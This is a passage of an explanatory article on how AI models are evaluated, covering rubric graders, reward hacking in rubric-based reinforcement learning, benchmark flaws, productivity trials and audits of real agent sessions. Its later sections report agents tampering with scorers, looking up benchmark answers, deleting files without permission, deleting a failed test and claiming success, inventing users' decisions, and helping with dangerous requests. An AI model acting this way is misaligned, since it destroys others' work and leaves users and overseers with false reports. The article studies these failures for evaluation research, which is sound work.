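On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark, the most common result was an exact tie between the two versions. The study also reports the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. The share was 0.599 on HealthBench, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. It was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which had about two criteria per question in the sample.

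Rubrics caught some errors much better than others. They often covered telling a seriously ill patient to wait, because physicians could anticipate that mistake. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they caught least often, although clinicians agreed these mattered. A physician who writes "recommends paracetamol" as a criterion may not think to add a penalty for every unsafe dose. Using a stronger grader didn't solve this, since ties were still the most common result with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

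A missed error in one answer needn't ruin a comparison of two models over thousands of answers if both make similar errors. But if one model gets doses wrong more often, these rubrics probably wouldn't lower its score by much.

Adding each known type of error to the rubric helped the grader, which then caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. However, it also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended. The researchers knew which errors to list because they had planted them, whereas the author of an ordinary rubric has to guess which errors will appear.

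### Models trained on rubrics

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, mostly for open-ended tasks that a program can't check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a language model to mark its answers against the rubric criteria. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

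When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the medical model's reward rose sharply, but the scores it received from three stronger models levelled off. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the credits the medical model had newly earned since the last check, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the better grader GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

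A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
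| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include and only 8.6% on errors or other things to avoid. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the "avoid" criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer.

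Using overall preferences to show that rubrics fail is a little awkward, because rubrics are supposed to improve on such preferences. The preferences also came from language models. But these judges favoured the shorter answers, whereas the usual bias is towards longer ones, and a separate analysis found that the trained model made more incorrect claims. It also made more claims in total, so the share that were wrong may not have increased.

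Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more weight on errors, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They also ran each set-up only once. Their training rubrics came from an automated system, and HealthBench's physician-written criteria are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include and 22.5% on things to avoid.

*EvidenceAgentBench* describes two commercial benchmarks in which penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the gap between the leading models. One benchmark covers interpreting pathology reports, and the other covers clinical-trial documents.

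Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the list the model trains on keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in the grader so they can see when a model begins to exploit those biases.

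Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to tell when to stop training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it is to write the same answers without it. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger models' scores. With the weaker grader, the training reward did not show when to stop, since it was still rising or close to its highest value at the end.

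### A study design for a summarizer

Suppose a news site wants to know whether a newly tuned summarizer, B, is better than its current one, A. The table shows one way to find out.

| Step | What the evaluators do | Distortion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| State the quality | Choose two measures before collecting data: important facts included, and claims that the article supports | Raters apply their own idea of quality, or evaluators pick whichever measure favours B |
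| Fix the length | Limit summaries to 60 words and hide anything beyond that from raters | Longer summaries contain more facts and look more thorough |
| Write the units | Have three people summarise each article without seeing A's or B's output, then list the facts | One writer's taste decides what is important |
| Add a control group | Collect overall ratings from one group with the article and another without it | Raters like a summary for reasons unrelated to the article |
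| Plant known errors | Change one fact in copies of some of A's and B's summaries | Raters give credit for claims they failed to check |
| Choose the sample size | Calculate how many articles the main comparison needs | Chance produces a difference or hides one |

The original Pyramid method, as Nawrath and colleagues describe it, weights each fact by the number of references that contain it. Here, a fact that all three writers mention would have three times the weight of a fact that only one mentions. The weights therefore depend on what several people independently thought was worth including, and nobody has to assign points.

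The control group measures a distortion without removing it. If raters prefer B by the same margin with and without the article, and the models' fact and claim scores don't differ, B's advantage probably comes from its writing style. Readers may value that style, but it isn't what the site set out to measure.

The planted errors show what share of mistakes raters miss, so evaluators can correct the raters' figures just as they would correct an LLM judge's. They should correct each system's figure separately, because raters may check confident writing less carefully. Suppose 10% of A's claims and 15% of B's are wrong. Raters catch 70% of the errors in A's summaries but only 40% of those in B's, and never flag a sound claim. The raters will report error rates of 7% for A and 6% for B, so B will look more accurate. Dividing each figure by the detection rate for that system gives the correct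 10% and 15%. The correction assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Evaluators can check this only partly, by having experts compare the two.

Both systems summarise the same articles, so the sample size needed depends on how much the difference between their scores varies across articles. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.25, the site needs about 200 articles for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05. At QAPyramid's pay rates, checking the 400 summaries against one reference per article would cost about $1,800. Using three references would cost up to three times as much, depending on how many facts they share.

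Raters who check claims will need help. In *DeepFact*, specialists became much more accurate when they saw evidence, while in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, a list of error types barely helped experts. Neither study isolates the effect of extra time. For the news site, the simplest help would be to keep the article open beside the summary, set no time limit, and have a model point to the passage relevant to each claim. The model will sometimes point to the wrong passage or give a bad reason, so the evaluators should also attach misleading notes to a few claims whose answers they know and count how often raters follow them.

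## Testing against correct answers and real outcomes

Someone who marks an answer against a list of criteria still has to judge whether it meets each one. For some tasks, evaluators can avoid that judgment by running the program a model wrote, comparing the model's final answer with the known correct one, or measuring how long the user took to finish the job.

### Automatic checks

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can also check any instruction that only requires counting, such as a 60-word limit or a request for a four-column table.

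Automatic checks catch errors that raters miss because a confident tone does not affect the checks, and a computer can run dozens of tests in the time a rater needs to write one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, one program passed every test its rater wrote, but the dataset's tests showed that it was faulty.

Evaluators can extend this approach to work with no single correct output, for example by checking whether a web application's buttons function. In November 2026, Arena described Interaction-as-a-Judge, a method in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) evaluates an application by operating it. Training with these interactions as the only reward raised a model's score by 50 points on Arena's scale, which corresponds to winning about 57% of decisive votes against an otherwise equal model. So Arena's voters seem to notice,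 on average, whether an application works.

A passing result means only that the answer satisfied the tests someone wrote, and those tests can be poor. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) gives several examples. On TAU-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent that did nothing outscored OpenAI's o3-mini. This can happen when a task is graded only on the final state of a database, because the right response to an impossible request is to leave the database unchanged. KernelBench grades small programs for graphics chips, and 31% of the programs from the company Sakana AI that it graded as correct were wrong. Fixing the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to repair, changed 24% of the rankings.

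Weak tests do more damage when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing the tests. If it makes 20 independent attempts and submits the first one that passes, the chance of a false success is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, because it makes whatever passed more likely next time, whether or not it was right.

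Answers can also leak, because benchmark makers often publish their tasks and solutions. These may then end up in a model's training data, and an agent with web access can look them up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with a language model helping to inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards when booking flights. A score based on the final result could easily fail to reflect either behavior.

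An agent that searches for a benchmark has evidently recognised that it is taking a test. Even if it never finds the answers, it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Some models cheat by attacking the check itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating, according to its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It thinks there were probably more attempts that failed.

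The security company Gray Swan started publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

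The rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If each scenario has only a few variants, 0.8% is only one or two runs, so the order of the best models is uncertain. The difference between the best and the worst is far too large to be due to chance, and it means the same automatic check can be fairly trustworthy for one model and close to useless for another.

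### Professionals comparing finished work

Much office work can't be judged by automatic tests alone. A program can check the sums in a budget presentation, but not whether a finance director could use it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) therefore had professionals compare models' work with work by people in their own occupation.

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 mostly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

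The main results come from 220 of these tasks. Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

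GDPval is still preference-based evaluation, because its main result is the share of comparisons that a model wins. But its raters are much better placed to judge than most, because they know the job, have the source files, and spend over an hour on a comparison. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues probably spent less than 90 seconds.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the October 2025 results. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent. But each task was compared nine times, and comparisons of the same task tend to have the same result, so the true margin could be as high as 7 points.

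Presentation influenced the results. Claude was especially good at document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by 5 points when the team told it to check its layouts by rendering them as images, avoid excess words, and check its work for correctness. Some of that gain may have come from fewer substantive mistakes, but the new prompt also eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

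A client who receives a report covered in black squares has a real complaint, so penalizing such defects is different from the bias toward bold text. The graders also considered substance, since Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. But the win rate doesn't measure how much each quality contributed, and a buyer who mainly needs correct figures may prefer a different model from the one that came first.

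The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but expertise and an extra hour evidently don't remove disagreement. Two experienced lawyers can reasonably prefer different memos. OpenAI also trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

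The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who favoured one company could have acted on these clues. OpenAI published results in which a competitor's model came first, which is some reassurance about its own role.

A more basic limit is that a win rate counts every loss equally. A memo that loses because it is dull lowers a model's score as much as one that loses because it would have led the client to break the law. GDPval's tasks also come with all the necessary context, while people at work often have to work out what the task is. The models did worse when the team removed some of that context.

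The 2025 figures are well out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that on GDPval-AA, the testing company's own version of the benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5 points higher than a model OpenAI had released a week earlier. Models have clearly improved, but that gain doesn't show how often a professional would now prefer the model's work to a colleague's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time models could save. In a simple version of the calculation, an expert would need $H$ hours to do the task alone. Getting and reviewing a model's attempt takes $R$ hours, and the expert accepts the attempt with probability $w$, or else does the whole task. The average time is then

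$$R+(1-w)H$$

which is less than $H$ whenever $w$ is greater than $R/H$. For a seven-hour task and a one-hour review, the model only has to succeed more than 14% of the time. But the formula assumes that the expert recognises bad work. If the expert accepts a flawed product, the time to repair it later doesn't appear anywhere. Finding out whether AI saves time in practice means timing people while they work.

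### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each job. The developers completed 246 jobs, and when AI was allowed they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

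Defining the jobs before the coin flip is important. Other trials have counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or encourage people to split a job into pieces. The METR trial estimated

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}}-1$$

with an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each job to be. The table shows what the results would mean for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

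| | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 |
| The developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, but it had slowed them down by about that much. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they perceived. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down by much.

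The time measurements were self-reported, although developers recorded their screens and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings. Misreporting is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the developers believed that AI was helping.

The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers knew their code very well, and their projects were large, with high standards for contributions. The researchers found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, accepts that developers may have been slower while feeling faster, but warns against generalising beyond these tasks and the models of early 2025. The participant adds that the result should still make people less confident in their own sense that they are faster now.

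An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Because the researchers set the task, the engineers had less of the detailed knowledge that made METR's participants hard to help.

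METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result excludes a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the jobs he or she was assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at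 once also found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

So people's liking for the tools had started to make it harder to measure whether the tools helped. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment (2026)* tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. It found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups, the overall estimate was 20%.

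People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey respondents and trial participants were different people, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR thinks may be because they had the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed in mind.

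METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks like those in the Google trial. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none. That would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of them from taking part.

People sometimes do prefer the chatbot that is better for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot made decisions more accurate, and people also enjoyed it more than the sycophantic one. It is hard to predict when people's preferences will differ from what benefits them, so an evaluator who cares about benefit has to measure it.

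### Records of real sessions

Randomised trials are slow and cover few people. Evaluators can instead examine records of an agent's work, which show both what the agent told the user and what it did.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from Transluce's own work. It looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work seem more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

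Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. It had to collect the agent's claims about its work and look for evidence of each one in the record. For example, if the agent claimed that the tests had passed, the judge checked whether the agent had run any. Cases counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into use. For each severe case, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decide whether to uphold the verdict.

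| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The study's opening figure of about 2% therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both sets, the rate of severe overselling is about 1.1%. The sets have different users, tasks and models, so it isn't clear why their rates differ so much. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion occurred in one user's sessions, possibly because that person's projects had unusually explicit review rules for agents to break.

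The true rate of misleading claims may be higher than reported. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* says the team tried hardest to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct, and that lies by omission were hard to catch because the judge had to search the whole record for something missing. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled sessions but did not publish its error rates, so readers cannot correct the percentages as Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend.

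The study also shows why the user's reaction is weak evidence. In another session, a faulty tool returned sixteen blank replies to questions the agent had asked the user. The agent invented the answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved them for other agents to follow. The user found out only after reading the summary and wondering where the decisions had come from. If the invented choices had been closer to what the user wanted, the session might have looked like a success.

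Arena collects records on a much larger scale. Since June 2026, it has ranked agents using sessions in which people give a model a job, such as building a website or analysing a file. Arena assigns the model at random, so a model can't gain from attracting easier tasks or more generous users. For a given measure $Y$, the effect of choosing model $j$ out of $J$ models is, in simplified form,

$$\tau_j = E[Y\mid j]-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}E[Y\mid k]$$

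If users approve 70% of a model's tasks and the average across all models is 62%, the effect is 8 percentage points. Arena reweights the sessions to correct for some models appearing more often than others, and gives recent sessions more weight.

The first version of the ranking combined five measures. Two came from the agent's software environment: how quickly it recovered after a command failed, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist. The other three were user reactions: clicks on an approve or disapprove button, praise or complaints in messages, and whether users accepted corrections they had asked for. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but users can still approve of work that failed. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes the bluff may well click approve.

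Arena revised its measures in November 2026, but they can still lead to different conclusions. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions as of 22 November. It combines task completion with praise, response to corrections and reliability in running commands. The table shows some of the leading models at their highest settings.

| Model | Overall index | Task completion |
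|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 1,303 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but is slightly behind Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so most of Fable's lead must come from the other measures. Some of that lead may be valuable, since people have good reason to want an agent that accepts correction. But on these figures, someone who mainly wants finished work has little reason to pay about four times as much per task for Fable.

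Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, is closer to Transluce's study. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that newer generations do better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

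Grok 4.7's position is surprising, because it cheated in 50.9% of runs in Gray Swan's tracker. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Gray Swan's scenarios give a model an opportunity to cheat, while most ordinary sessions may offer little incentive to. Real sessions give a better estimate of how often users meet a problem today, but designed tests are more useful for finding out what a model might do in a situation that is still rare.

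In December, Arena combined the two approaches. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 models with public weights, running as agents in an environment cut off from the internet. The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Other models judged whether the agents had helped. On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

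Arena ran each request five times per model, and MiniMax complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, the figure would have been about 95%. It therefore seems to refuse some requests reliably and to be inconsistent on many others. Running each request only once would not have shown this.

In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before finally refusing. A rater who read only the final message would have seen a refusal.

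### Work that only a reader can judge

Some requests have no outcome beyond someone's reaction. There is no test for whether a wedding toast is touching or a logo is attractive, and two accurate explanations of the same idea may suit different readers. In these cases, preference is the right measure because the purpose of the work is to please its audience. The best judge is the person the work is for, so a child's opinion of a bedtime story is more useful than a contracted rater's.

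Even these requests often have parts that evaluators can check. A cover letter should sound like the applicant, which only the applicant can judge, but it also mustn't claim a degree they don't have. Evaluators can reject letters that contain false claims and then ask which of the rest people prefer. Since July 2026, Arena has published a ranking based on both votes and factual accuracy, though combining the two in one score can let a popular style make up for mistakes.

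Other work has an outcome, but it arrives too late or depends on too many other things. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and a good plan can fail because of a recession. Evaluators may have to rely on opinions here too. An experienced investor would probably judge the plan better than the entrepreneur who asked for it and hopes it will work.
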